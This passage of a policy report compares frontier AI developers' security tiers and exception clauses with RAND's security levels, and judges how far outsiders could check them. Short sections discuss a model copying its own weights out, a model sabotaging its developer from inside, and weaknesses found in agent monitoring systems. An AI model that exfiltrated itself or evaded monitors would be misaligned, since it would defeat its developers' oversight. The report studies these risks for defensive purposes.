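| Two independent layers of security | A general commitment to defence in depth | No stated number of layers |

Judged by the attackers it is meant to stop, ASL-3 meets SL3 against most outsiders but falls between SL2 and SL3 overall. The two-person approval makes a somewhat higher level plausible in practice, but Anthropic does not promise that this control would stop the insiders ASL-3 excludes. The match has been less certain since February 2026, because Anthropic's policy no longer includes the lists of attackers.

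### What published comparisons found

No published study appears to assign a RAND level to every developer's tiers. The most detailed comparison comes from SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gives each result as a percentage.

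Two of their measures roughly correspond to the two ways of matching. The first is whether a framework specifies how secure a model must be at each capability level. G42 scored highest, with 90%, followed by Google DeepMind and Meta with 75% each. OpenAI scored lowest, with 10%, because it does not say how much security would be enough.

The other criterion is whether a framework specifies its security measures and how the company will know that they work. Amazon scored highest, at 74%, largely because it describes its security infrastructure over nearly three pages. Microsoft scored 49%, Anthropic and OpenAI 40% each, Meta 10%, and xAI 0%.

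The companies' ranking therefore depends heavily on the measure. Meta is far ahead of OpenAI on stated goals but far behind it on controls, so two analysts who read the same documents could reasonably disagree about which company's policy is stronger.

These percentages do not convert into RAND levels. Stelling and colleagues say they assess whether commitments are present, not how good they are, so a company could score well by clearly stating a modest goal. Google was one of only two companies to score above zero for a quantitative security threshold, which Stelling and colleagues credit partly to its use of the RAND levels. That score is based on Google's own claim, so it is not independent evidence that Google's security reaches the level.

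The study also quotes a passage from G42's framework that the company's summary leaves out. At one or more of its levels, G42 wants security strong enough to make theft "highly unlikely", even by state-sponsored groups. Judged by the type of attacker, this goal would match at least SL4, which covers the standard operations of such groups. But the controls in G42's summary look more like SL3, and they include nothing comparable to the four independent layers of security that RAND lists for SL4.

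Stelling and colleagues also report that no company proved its security measures sufficient to meet its own thresholds, which limits how far anyone can trust a match between a developer's tier and a RAND level. Amazon came closest because some of its measures use formal methods, which are mathematical checks that a system behaves as specified. But these checks show only that a particular component works as designed, and a thief may find a way around it.

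METR published the latest edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* on 9 December 2025. Stelling and colleagues class it among the analyses that describe frameworks without scoring them. It helps readers find the relevant passages, but it does not rank the tiers by how strong an attack they could withstand.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), part of the institute's AI Safety Index, notes that Google maps its recommended security levels for misuse to RAND's. The institute assessed Google's September 2025 framework, in which those levels were plain Level 2. The GovAI team member assessed the April 2026 version, so the two analyses differ because Google changed the tier.

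*All the labs AI safety plans* (2025), an online comparison, summarises Google DeepMind's safeguards as "RAND-based security controls". This is slightly wrong, because Google adopts RAND's goals but declines to adopt its list of controls.

All these comparisons except the GovAI one date from 2025. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI have since revised their policies, so the 2025 scores do not describe their current tiers.

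### The tiers compared

The fourth column of the table below is this report's own inference from each policy's wording, and does not come from the developers or any published analysis. It is based on the kinds of attackers named in each tier. Where a policy names no specific kind of attacker, the entry is left open, even if the policy lists some controls.

Confidence in a match is high if the policy states a RAND level outright. It is medium if the attackers the policy describes fit one level fairly well, or if the policy claims a level only in general terms. It is low if the wording could fit several levels, or if the controls fit a much lower level than the wording suggests.

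| Developer and tier | Level the developer claims | Level analysts assign | Inferred level | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic:** ASL-2 | None | None found | SL2 | Medium |
| **Anthropic:** ASL-3, October 2024 to May 2025 | None | None found | About SL3, apart from insiders working for a state | Medium |
| **Anthropic:** ASL-3 from May 2025 | None | None found | Between SL2 and SL3 | Medium; low since February 2026 |
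| **Anthropic:** ASL-4, now dropped | None | None found | SL4 or SL5 | Low |
| **Anthropic:** 2026 recommendations to the industry for the two highest thresholds | Roughly SL4 | None found | SL4 | High, but not a commitment by Anthropic |
| **Google:** Level 2+ | SL2 as a baseline, with additions | SL2 with additions (GovAI team member, 2026) | Between SL2 and SL3 | Medium |
| **Google:** Level 3 | Generally aligned with SL3 | None independent of Google's claim | SL3 | Medium |
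| **Google:** Level 4 | Generally aligned with SL4 | None independent of Google's claim | SL4 | Medium |
| **OpenAI:** High | None | None found | Open | No specific attacker |
| **OpenAI:** Critical | None | None found | Open | No published standard |
| **Meta:** high and critical risk | None | None found | Open | No specific attacker |
| **Microsoft:** baseline | None | None found | Open | No specific attacker |
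| **Microsoft:** high risk | Uses RAND as a benchmark, without choosing a level | None found | SL3 | Medium |
| **Microsoft:** critical risk | Uses RAND as a benchmark, without choosing a level | None found | Open | No specific attacker |
| **Amazon:** single set of protections | None | None found | Open | No specific attacker |
| **xAI:** Security Goal | None | None found | SL3 or SL4 | Low |
| **G42:** Level 1 | None in its summary | None found | None, because G42 might release the weights | Not applicable |
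| **G42:** Levels 2 to 4 | None in its summary | None found | At least SL4 where the goal includes state-sponsored groups; otherwise open | Low |

Microsoft's high-risk tier is the closest match to SL3 among the tiers whose developers claim no level. Its wording is close to RAND's description of OC3, and it excludes no insiders. The match would be stronger if Microsoft's examples included approval by a second person. Google's Level 3 has the clearer label, but it applies only once Google has used a model to speed up AI research substantially. Microsoft's tier already applies to models that give meaningful help with weapons or cyberattacks.

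The entry for ASL-2 is only medium because Anthropic and RAND describe their attackers differently. Anthropic wants to stop most "opportunistic" attackers, and RAND uses the same word for its second class of attackers. But SL2 should stop moderate-effort professional attacks as well as untargeted ones, and an opportunist may give up sooner than a professional who has chosen a target.

xAI's place depends almost entirely on its list of attackers. The list includes state-sponsored actors, which would mean SL4 if the company could probably stop the usual operations of state hackers. Nothing in the text shows that its controls would achieve this. A lower level is quite possible.

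Several measures in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* resemble parts of RAND's SL3 list, so the entry for High would be different if controls decided the level. But the framework doesn't say which attacker High is meant to withstand, and assigning it a RAND level would suggest more precision than the text has.

### What a RAND level leaves out

RAND's scale measures how hard it is to steal weights, but Google and Meta also want their tiers to stop people from altering them.

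Some defences against theft do little to prevent sabotage. Limiting outgoing data hinders a thief, but a saboteur may need to send out almost nothing. They only need to gain permission to overwrite the weights or add harmful examples to the training data. A company could therefore reach SL4 against theft and still be poorly protected against tampering. Background checks and access limits help with both, but a theft level does not show whether the company checks its training data or would notice an altered model.

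A model that copies its own weights out of the company fits the scale even less well. RAND sorts attacks by the people, time and money behind them. The model needs no budget of its own, may already have access to internal systems, and can work at all hours in many copies. Its access resembles an insider's, which would suggest OC3, but its hacking skill could far exceed a typical employee's. Each new generation of models is also more capable, so the attacker grows stronger along with the asset being protected.

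In March 2026, METR reported that a staff member had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems for AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. The RAND levels are designed for human thieves, so a company's level could stay the same whether or not it fixed flaws like these.

A tier's RAND level for weights does not show how well the developer protects its training methods, new model designs and test results. A rival could use these to build a comparable model without copying any weights, and *AI Security Priorities* suggests separate standards for them.

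## Which definitions are too vague to check?

A security tier constrains a developer only if the developer can fail it. One test is whether an outside auditor who was free to read every internal document, question any employee and hire people to attack the systems could find that the company had failed the tier.

A secret standard can pass this test if it isn't vague: the company must have written it down in advance and must show it to the auditor. A tier can also pass and still be weak. For example, a promise that every employee will use a password is easy to check but would stop few thieves.

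Even a vague definition can be checked in extreme cases. If a hobbyist could download the weights in an afternoon, few people would call the company well protected. It is harder to judge a company with good ordinary security that a determined criminal group might defeat, and most leading developers are probably in this position.

### Anthropic and "most attackers"

From October 2024 until February 2026, Anthropic's ASL-3 standard required it to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". An auditor could not apply "most attackers" without knowing how to count them. Amateurs far outnumber organised criminals, so a company could stop most attackers and still lose its weights to the few skilled ones. Anthropic listed the groups in scope but did not specify what success rate counted as "highly protected".

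Suppose the auditor hires ten professionals, gives them three months and $1 million, and they copy the weights. Anthropic could answer that it was highly protected but unlucky. If a defence stops 70% of such attacks, a single test will end in theft 30% of the time. Three independent teams would all succeed only about 3% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3), so three thefts would be strong evidence of failure. A clear verdict would require the standard to set in advance how many tests to run and how many thefts count as failing.

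In its 2026 policy, Anthropic promises to keep its ASL-3 protections or replace them with measures at least as robust. This promise is more modest but in one respect easier to check, because an auditor can compare today's controls with those of May 2025. If Anthropic had dropped two-person approval without replacing it, the auditor could find a failure. If Anthropic had replaced it with another control, it would be harder to judge whether the new one was at least as robust.

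Anthropic defends its loose wording by saying that a specific list of controls for future models is "overly rigid". Threats change faster than policies, which is a good reason not to fix the details years ahead. It is a weaker reason to leave today's controls unspecified, because Anthropic can revise its policy quickly, as its frequent revisions in 2026 show. A company could abuse this by loosening a precise rule just before breaking it, but readers would see the change. Nobody outside the company can see when it starts to interpret "highly protected" more loosely.

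### Google and "generally aligned with"

Google writes that each of its numbered security levels means controls "at a level generally aligned with" the RAND level of the same number. RAND's goals give the auditor a specific attacker to consider, an advantage over OpenAI's wording. But "generally" doesn't specify how far Google's controls can fall short. If the auditor found that Google could stop most insiders but few crime syndicates, they could not say whether its security was still generally aligned with SL3.

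The words "may include" cause a similar problem at Level 2+. The auditor could not fail Google for having no dedicated insider risk team, because that measure is only an example.

Google replies that RAND warns against treating its benchmarks as a compliance regime. That warning justifies departing from individual measures on RAND's list, but not leaving the departures unrecorded. Google could explain each departure to the auditor, much as signatories of the EU Code must justify their replacement measures to the regulator.

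Google also expects the measures at each level to "evolve substantially", and says it may wait until a model reaches a threshold to choose specific mitigations. Waiting lets it respond to the attackers it faces at the time, but Google would be choosing its standard when it has the most to lose from a strict one, because the model would be finished or nearly finished. Google already sets alert thresholds to show when a model is nearing a CCL, and it could write down the required measures when a model reaches an alert threshold, so that the auditor could compare them with what Google built.

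### OpenAI and "sufficiently minimize"

OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm" before it deploys a model with High capability, and "appropriate security controls" while it develops one. "Sufficiently" sets no limit on the risk that may remain, and "appropriate" leaves open which attackers the controls should be designed to stop. The vagueness of "appropriate" matters more for theft, because OpenAI uses "sufficiently minimize" mainly for misuse and for models that act against their developer's wishes.

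OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said that the new version had "stronger requirements for what it means to 'sufficiently minimize'" risks. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the High standard "super vague" and objected that sufficiently minimizing the risk would be the right requirement at any level of danger, so the phrase doesn't distinguish High from other levels. The objection is correct about the phrase. An auditor could instead use the targets that OpenAI sets for its safeguards, if OpenAI recorded them before testing, but it has published none for security.

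Some of the High security practices are easy to check. But if one engineer copied the weights without anyone else's approval, an auditor could not call it a failure, because under the definition access only "may require additional approvals".

AI Lab Watch suggested more informative statements that OpenAI could make. The company could report that competent testers tried a particular attack and failed, name an attack it believes it can withstand and explain why, or say which attackers it does not expect to stop. None of these statements requires publishing a full list of controls.

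The usual defence of vague definitions is that detail helps attackers. OpenAI reserves the right to redact or summarise its disclosures to protect safety and intellectual property, and Anthropic has a similar rule. The risk of helping attackers is a good reason to withhold network diagrams, unfixed flaws and the names of the people who approve access, but a poor reason to withhold a rule that two people must approve every copy. A thief who read that rule would learn to find an accomplice or a second password, but a competent thief would plan for that anyway. The risk is also no reason to be vague with an auditor who has agreed to keep the details confidential.

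OpenAI has published more exact commitments on a related subject. In August 2026, it described how it monitors its models during training and testing for signs of unauthorised access or data theft. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are supposed to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI said the monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the models it monitors. An auditor could check both time limits against the logs, although the first is only an aim. OpenAI could set a similar limit for investigating an unusual transfer of weights.

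### Wording that would permit a verdict

The replacements below are illustrations, and no developer has adopted them.

| Current or recent wording | What the auditor cannot settle | Wording that would permit a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic:** "most attackers" | How to count attackers, and how often the defence may fail | In three tests a year, each by ten professionals with three months and $1 million, at most one team copies the weights |
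| **Google:** "generally aligned with" | How far security may fall short of RAND's goal | Security meets RAND's goal, and a written record justifies every benchmark measure that Google has replaced |
| **Google:** "may include" | Whether any listed measure is compulsory | "Includes at least" |
| **OpenAI:** "appropriate security controls" | Which attacker the controls should suit | Controls that pass set tests against every attacker named in a dated threat model |
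| **OpenAI:** "may require additional approvals" | When a second person must agree | A second person approves every copy of the weights |
| **OpenAI:** "sufficiently minimize" | How much risk may remain | Each safeguard reaches a target that OpenAI recorded before testing it |

Precise wording has drawbacks too. A company that makes an exact commitment can break it in a trivial way, as Anthropic did when it finished a round of tests three days late, while a competitor with a vaguer policy has no breach to report. Staff may also work to satisfy the rule when the danger is now elsewhere. Developers can reduce both problems by writing exact rules only for the few controls that matter most, such as who can copy the weights.

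Testing the whole defence also becomes unaffordable at the higher RAND levels. Going by RAND's budget limits, a realistic test might cost about $1 million at SL3 and $10 million at SL4, and no auditor could stage an SL5 attack. Auditors would have to check individual controls and test single steps of an attack, for example by giving testers an employee's password and seeing how far they get. Developers prefer to specify results and leave the controls open, but this works least well for the most dangerous models because nobody can measure the result directly.

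Some vagueness comes from the science, so better drafting would not remove it. An auditor has to know whether a model has crossed a capability threshold before judging whether it has the right protection. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that its preset thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished.

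Anthropic applied the safeguards whenever it was unsure whether a model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI says it has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. An auditor can check this kind of rule without determining whether the model actually crossed the threshold. They need only establish whether the company had ruled that out and, if it had not, whether it applied the tier.

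### Exception clauses

A developer can define a security tier precisely and still allow itself exceptions to meeting it. These exceptions differ in how easily the developer can use them and whether anyone else would find out.

| Developer | When the exception applies | Conditions | Public notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Google** | Google "otherwise" judges the level of security adequate | None fixed | None required |
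| **OpenAI** | Another developer has a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Three, including staying more protective than that developer | Required |
| **Anthropic** | Industry-wide risk is high, but Anthropic goes ahead partly because competitors already create much of it | A written comparison with competitors; approval by the board and the Trust if the argument plays a major role | In the Risk Report, with possible redactions |
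| **Meta** | Preventing theft of a critical-risk model is not technically feasible or commercially practicable | None stated | None stated |

Google's exception is the hardest to violate. An auditor could object only that Google had not assessed the lower security as adequate, and the framework does not require Google to put that assessment in writing. Google could also rely on grounds the framework does not list, because the two it gives are only examples: comparable protection on similar models and the benefits of publishing the weights.

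The comparison with similar models also permits circular reasoning. Two companies could each justify their security by citing the other's, without either showing that its own would stop a thief. The wording does not limit the comparison to other companies' models, so Google could in principle compare a new model with one of its own.

Google argues that protecting one model achieves little if an equally capable one is easy to steal. That supports having an exception, at least where the other model is as useful to a thief, but not an open-ended one that Google can use without telling anyone, especially as Google acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

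OpenAI accepts much the same argument about competitors but attaches more conditions. It must first "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It may then lower its own requirements in that area if it meets three conditions:

1. It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
2. It publicly acknowledges the change.
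3. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

The first condition depends on what "meaningfully" means. An auditor could check the second in minutes. The third is harder to check because it requires knowledge of competitors' security, which they rarely publish. Even so, OpenAI has to stay above the weaker developer's standard, whereas Google's example lets Google match it. AI Lab Watch doubted that OpenAI would keep its word but welcomed the clause, partly because it might make it easier for the company to admit that its safeguards were inadequate.

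The clause leaves two gaps. First, OpenAI does not say clearly whether the clause covers protection against theft. It allows lower "safeguards", a word that OpenAI sometimes uses to include security controls and sometimes sets apart from them. Second, a competitor's behaviour can influence a release decision without triggering the clause, because the Safety Advisory Group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, among other factors, when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI could therefore accept weaker safeguards through its normal process, which does not require it to admit this publicly.

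Anthropic uses competitors' conduct to decide whether to go ahead despite high overall risk, not to lower its ASL-3 protections. If it cites their conduct to justify going ahead, it must compare its abilities and safeguards with theirs, explain how the comparison affected its decision, describe the benefits of continuing, and report what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. An auditor could check that the report includes all of this. But unlike OpenAI, Anthropic does not have to stay ahead of the competitors it compares itself with.

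Meta's tier definition includes an exception, and an auditor could not tell whether a control was unaffordable or just inconvenient. Microsoft has less need for a separate exception because existing tools can already lower a model's risk rating, and therefore its tier. xAI has no higher tier that would require an exception.

### Who decides that a tier is met

At Anthropic, staff experts draft the Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate. The board and the Trust see the decision only afterwards, unless the argument about competitors played a major role in it.

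The Safety Advisory Group advises OpenAI's leadership, which also appoints the group's members and chair. Members serve one-year terms, so a member who often objected might not be reappointed. The board can formally reverse a decision, but AI Lab Watch expected that neither the group nor the board would successfully oppose the leadership.

Google is the least specific. It says that an "appropriate governance function" must accept the remaining risk before an outside release, and that responsibilities are clearly allocated across the organisation, but it does not name a committee or a job title. For security, it says only "we assess". An auditor could not tell from the framework who has to sign off. Google does promise to review its adherence to the framework at least once a year and report the result to its corporate governance bodies.

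Outside review of these decisions is limited. According to AI Lab Watch, OpenAI promised independent third-party audits of its capability tests in its 2023 framework, then ignored the promise. Under the current version, outsiders test capabilities and safeguards only when OpenAI thinks a release warrants it. Security gets more outside review, because OpenAI requires regular third-party audits at High. The auditors check its controls against "relevant standards" and "identified threats", but OpenAI identifies the threats, and its leadership decides whether the result is good enough.

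Anthropic's yearly outside review still covers only procedure, but its rules for the deeper review of Risk Reports are much closer to the auditor test. The reviewing organisation must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the reviewers must have no close personal ties to its staff. Reviewers receive the report with only legally necessary redactions, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments, including any disagreement, within 30 days. But this review is required only in narrow circumstances or at the Trust's request, and Anthropic does not have to change course if the reviewers disagree.

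The EU's AI Office is the closest thing to an auditor with power over the companies, because signatories of the Code must send it a largely unredacted account of their security. But it judges them against the Code rather than their own published tiers, and a developer could meet either standard without meeting the other.

Anthropic says that no well-established organisations or procedures yet exist for reviewing reports like its own, and describes its approach as an experiment. It also concedes that one developer's idea of good risk mitigation "may be very different from another's". It thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate.

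## Do any of the tiers promise protection against states?

No developer clearly promises to stop a state that has singled it out and wants its most capable model. xAI and G42 come closest, but neither specifies what kind of state operation it means. Anthropic and Google recommend such protection to the whole industry, but only for models that cross their highest thresholds.

### Three kinds of state attack

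An auditor checking a promise about "state actors" would first have to ask which of three attacks the developer meant.

- **Untargeted hacking.** A state group scans the internet for servers with a known flaw, or sends the same forged email to thousands of companies, and takes whatever it can get. This is close to OC2.
- **A standard operation against one company (OC4).** An intelligence service chooses a developer, studies its staff and systems, and assigns a team. RAND puts the budget at up to $10 million.
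- **A top-priority operation (OC5).** One of the most capable states decides that it must have the weights. The budget limit rises to $1 billion.

A developer that can keep out professional criminals can probably also keep out untargeted state hacking, so a promise to stop such hacking adds little. Promises to stop OC4 and OC5 operations are harder to keep, and a defence that defeats most OC4 operations could still fail against an OC5 attacker with a hundred times the budget.

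RAND's figures are upper limits, and a targeted operation can cost much less. For example, a state may be able to recruit an unhappy engineer with only a few meetings and some money.

### Where each developer stands

The table sorts the developers by what they say about state operations aimed at them. Some appear more than once because their tiers differ.

| Position | Developer and tier | Decisive wording |
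|---|---|---|
| **Binds itself, loosely** | G42, at one or more of its levels | Theft "highly unlikely", even by state-sponsored groups |
| **Binds itself, loosely** | xAI, Security Goal | "state-sponsored actors" |
| **Recommends it to the industry** | Anthropic, for novel weapons and automated research | "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
| **Recommends it to the industry** | Google, Level 4 | "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole" |
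| **Excludes it** | Anthropic, ASL-3 | Out of scope: "state-sponsored programs that specifically target us" |
| **Leaves it out by naming others** | Google, Level 2+ | "well-resourced non-state external actors" |
| **Leaves it out by naming others** | Microsoft, high risk | "most cybercrime groups and insider threats" |
| **Says nothing specific** | OpenAI, High | "external and internal adversaries" |
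| **Says nothing specific** | Meta, high and critical risk | "internal and external threat actors" |
| **Says nothing specific** | Amazon, single set of protections | "advanced threat actors" |
| **Says nothing specific** | Microsoft, critical risk | "the highest level of security safeguards" |

Google's Level 4 is the hardest tier to match to a RAND level. *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) would bind the company to roughly SL4, but an exception clause lets it accept less.

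The wording in the table that excludes states from ASL-3 comes from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which is no longer in force. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report still excludes sophisticated insiders, and states that use new chains of zero-day flaws, from the scope of ASL-3.

Anthropic used to promise more. Its ASL-4 standard, which it dropped in February 2026 before reaching the threshold, was meant to stop theft by states. None of the eight developers grouped in the table has made a plainer promise about states.

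The withdrawn promise was also less firm than it looked, because, as GovAI points out, an exception clause made all of Anthropic's old commitments conditional in principle. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strong protection and could lower it if competitors lagged behind. Now it starts from weaker protection and strengthens it if competitors do the same or if Anthropic has a clear lead. The starting point matters because Anthropic will often know too little about its competitors to tell whether the conditions for a change are met.

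Anthropic still has one plan for protecting against the strongest states, which is to run research projects on extreme security. It can complete these projects even if the results never protect a model.

Anthropic has also named states as a concern in its work on jailbreaks. One goal in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* was to find jailbreaks well enough to help it stay ahead of "even state-sponsored threat actors with large teams". Anthropic declared the goal complete in October 2026 after comparing its automated system with its bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting jailbreaks. That comparison does not show how well the safeguards would hold up against a state's team, and a state that stole the weights would not need a jailbreak.

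### A recruited employee

Suppose a foreign intelligence service recruits an engineer who helps run a developer's leading model. The engineer already has authorized access to the servers that hold the weights and copies the weights out over several weeks, so the service doesn't need to find a new software flaw. Suppose also that the model has crossed the developer's threshold for help with weapons, and the developer had done everything its policy requires.

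The theft alone would not prove that any of the eight developers had broken a promise, though it would raise the most doubt about Microsoft and G42.

Anthropic excludes this engineer from the scope of ASL-3. According to ai.rud.is, the August report lists ten security controls, including two-person approval for access to weights, limits on outgoing data, and hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts. The theft would suggest a breach of ASL-3 only if Anthropic had weakened its controls. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether it had, because Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without showing which six.

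**Google** includes "insider threats" in Level 2+. It limits outside attackers to non-state groups but sets no such limit on insiders, so on a plain reading the engineer is covered. However, Google promises only measures "designed to address" the risk, so it would not break its promise if those measures failed.

**Microsoft** requires security that protects against "most cybercrime groups and insider threats". One successful insider attack would contradict this promise if "most" applies only to the cybercrime groups, but Microsoft could call the attack an exception if "most" also applies to insiders.

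**Meta** promises protections against exfiltration for high-risk models and makes no exception for spies. If spies stole such a model, the protections would have failed, but Meta could still say it had kept its promise to have them. If they stole a critical-risk model, Meta could also say that stopping trained spies was not "commercially practicable".

**OpenAI** could have followed every practice it requires at High. But its *Frontier Governance Framework* gives approval by several people as an example of its controls, so if the engineer needed nobody's approval, OpenAI might face a charge under California law of making false statements in the framework.

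Amazon does not name any class of attacker in its framework and does not clearly apply its two-person rules to copying weights, so a state's theft of the weights would not contradict the framework.

**xAI** names both insiders and state-sponsored actors, so the engineer is covered on both grounds. But like Google, it promises only that its protections are designed to stop them, without promising that they will succeed.

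**G42** would face the strongest evidence of failure if the stolen model belonged to a level whose goal is to make theft "highly unlikely". Suppose "highly unlikely" means a 2% chance of theft in a year, and security that misses the goal allows a 30% chance. A theft would then be 15 times as likely if G42 had missed its goal as if it had met it. The theft wouldn't prove that G42 had missed its goal, but G42 would need good evidence to show that it had met it.

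The EU Code of Practice could cover more threats than some of these policies, because its definition of insiders includes industrial spies who have infiltrated the company. Anthropic might therefore have to answer to the EU's AI Office for a theft even if it had kept all its published promises.

Anthropic's recommendations for the industry include a standard that fits this case. For automated research, Anthropic recommends that "even malicious employees and other insiders with maximal levels of access" gain no significant help in causing a catastrophe, and that the controls restrict everyone, "up to and including the company's CEO". Because this is only a recommendation for the industry, it would not bind Anthropic when the engineer copied the weights.

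### Whether a company can stop a state

Anthropic said that one company might be unable to reach the highest levels alone, citing RAND's finding that reaching SL5 would probably require help from the national security community.

AI developers have good reason not to promise that they can stop OC5 operations, the ones to which a state gives top priority. A company cannot use secret intelligence to check its staff, and it cannot arrest or expel foreign agents, so it would mislead the public if it claimed that it could defeat such an operation by itself.

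The argument is a much weaker excuse for a developer not to promise resistance to OC4 operations. RAND's statement is about SL5, whereas Anthropic recommends roughly SL4, so it presumably thinks developers can reach that level.

Some evidence suggests that SL4 is also out of reach for now. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's August report said that no leading developer, including Anthropic, could stop sophisticated insiders and states that use new zero-day chains. Anthropic knows its own weaknesses, so its admission about itself is credible. Its claim about competitors is weaker evidence, because companies rarely see one another's defences. Neither claim shows what a developer could achieve with several years of preparation.

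Anthropic also gave three reasons to expect the task to become harder:

- Developers are adding computing capacity from many providers, and some of these have less mature security than others.
- AI models are improving faster than the defences around them, which helps attackers.
- Developers are closing other ways of getting at a model's abilities, for example by checking customers' identities and making distillation harder. Theft then becomes more attractive by comparison.

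All three are reasons to start early. A developer that waits until its model crosses the highest threshold will have to protect more systems from a more determined thief.

AI can also help the defenders. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in November 2026 that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). He called this representative of what AI was uncovering across the industry. The total does not show how many of the flaws a thief could have used, but it suggests that a state might have had easier ways in than a new zero-day flaw, and that developers can close some of them without government help.

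### What protection costs

Google most openly cites "costs to innovation" as a reason not to promise protection against states, but it does not estimate them, so nobody can check whether they outweigh the benefit of stopping a state.

Anthropic's experience suggests that moderate protection is manageable for a company. It wrote that it had put its ASL-3 safeguards in place at "reasonable costs to the operation of the company", but warned that this might not hold for higher levels. In its current policy, it acknowledges that ambitious goals can require sacrifices from several parts of the company and conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities". These burdens are real, but companies also have a commercial reason to exaggerate them.

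In November 2026, Anthropic delayed training its next model by six weeks, partly to better protect its weights. Amodei called the delay substantial because leading American companies are often only a few months apart. He put the gap between American and Chinese models at six to 12 months, according to Mathur.

Six weeks is 12% to 23% of that gap (6 ÷ 52 and 6 ÷ 26). If a Chinese intelligence service stole the finished model, the gap would disappear for that model. For a developer that cares only about its lead over Chinese competitors, a six-week delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the chance of such a theft by more than 12 to 23 percentage points, depending on the size of the gap.

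This calculation leaves out several factors. The developer might also lose ground to American competitors, which is a reason against the delay. But the thief might use the model to cause serious harm, and better security may protect later models too, which are both reasons for it. Anthropic also used the six weeks for other safety work, so security alone might have taken less time. The figures show that a delay of weeks can be reasonable even on competitive grounds alone, but they aren't enough to determine how much security a developer should have.

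### Whether one company's effort matters

Anthropic and Google argue that strong security at one company achieves little if its competitors are easy to steal from. How true this is depends on whether an attacker could steal a comparable model from one of them.

Suppose three developers have equally capable models, and each has a 30% chance of losing its weights to a state in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 66%. If one developer cuts its own risk to 5%, the overall chance falls to about 53%. That improvement is worthwhile, but the other two developers still leave a large risk. The benefit could shrink to almost nothing if the thief moves on to a weaker target.

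If nobody else has a model comparable to the leading developer's, however, cutting that developer's risk from 30% to 5% cuts the world's risk by the same amount. Anthropic partly accepts this in its conditional promise that, when it has a clear lead, it will delay a model capable of automating research.

The argument also applies better to pauses than to security. A developer that requires two people to approve every copy of its weights loses some time but can keep competing. Security measures that would halt research for months are closer to the kind of pause that worries Anthropic.

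GovAI agrees that the collective action problem is real and thinks it is better for a company to admit its limits than to maintain promises it won't fulfill. It also warns that strict promises give a company a reason not to admit that its model has crossed a threshold, if crossing it triggers very costly security or a pause. A promise to stop states could therefore make a developer less honest about what its models can do.

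That danger is a reason to have outsiders judge whether a model has crossed the threshold, but it does not show that a weaker promise is the best answer. GovAI itself suggests commitments that Anthropic could make without waiting for competitors, such as minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals. A developer could make a similar commitment for security against states. It would not guarantee success, but an auditor could easily check it.

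### Are states the likeliest thieves?

The most serious objection to tiers that stop short of protection against states is that states are the attackers most likely to steal the most capable models. If so, a tier that covers only criminals and corporate spies leaves out the most important threat.

The developers' own statements support much of this objection. Google expects that well-resourced states might want models with strong cyber capabilities. In a 2026 statement on open-weight models, Anthropic quoted US Vice President JD Vance's warning that "authoritarian regimes have stolen and used AI" for military and surveillance purposes. Anthropic added that the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret and given only to China's military and security services. A government that wants such a model could steal one instead of training it, though Anthropic was not writing about the theft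 of weights.

The objection is strongest for models that automate AI research, because a thief would need a lot of computing power to exploit one. Few criminal groups have that much, but some states do. A criminal group might still steal the weights to sell them, and a state would be an obvious buyer.

Anthropic reasoned differently when it narrowed ASL-3 in May 2025. It said the dangers it foresaw from a model able to do an entry-level researcher's work came from the model sabotaging the company from inside, and generally did not depend on stolen weights. Sabotage may be the greater danger while a model can do only junior work, but a state would gain much more from stealing a model that could replace a whole research team.

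For weapons, the objection is less convincing at lower thresholds, where a model mainly helps beginners. A state could learn more from a model that replaces scarce specialists, and Anthropic starts to recommend SL4 at that threshold.

Stolen weights also lose value over time. If Chinese developers are six to 12 months behind, stealing a model gains them roughly that much time, after which they could build an equivalent themselves. The theft matters more if the model can speed up AI research, because the thief could use that time to build something better.

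### What developers ask of governments

Anthropic has long expected to need governments' help to reach the highest levels of protection. It hoped that by the time its models were capable enough to need that protection, the dangers would be obvious and it could coordinate with governments worldwide. In February 2026, it acknowledged that governments had acted slowly. It still wants third parties to judge developers' safety arguments, using similar standards of evidence across countries.

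Amodei made more detailed proposals in an essay on 30 November. Developers would have to assess security risks before training a new leading model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release, according to Mathur. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported that the proposals went further than the self-policing agreement Anthropic and other AI companies had signed with President Trump.

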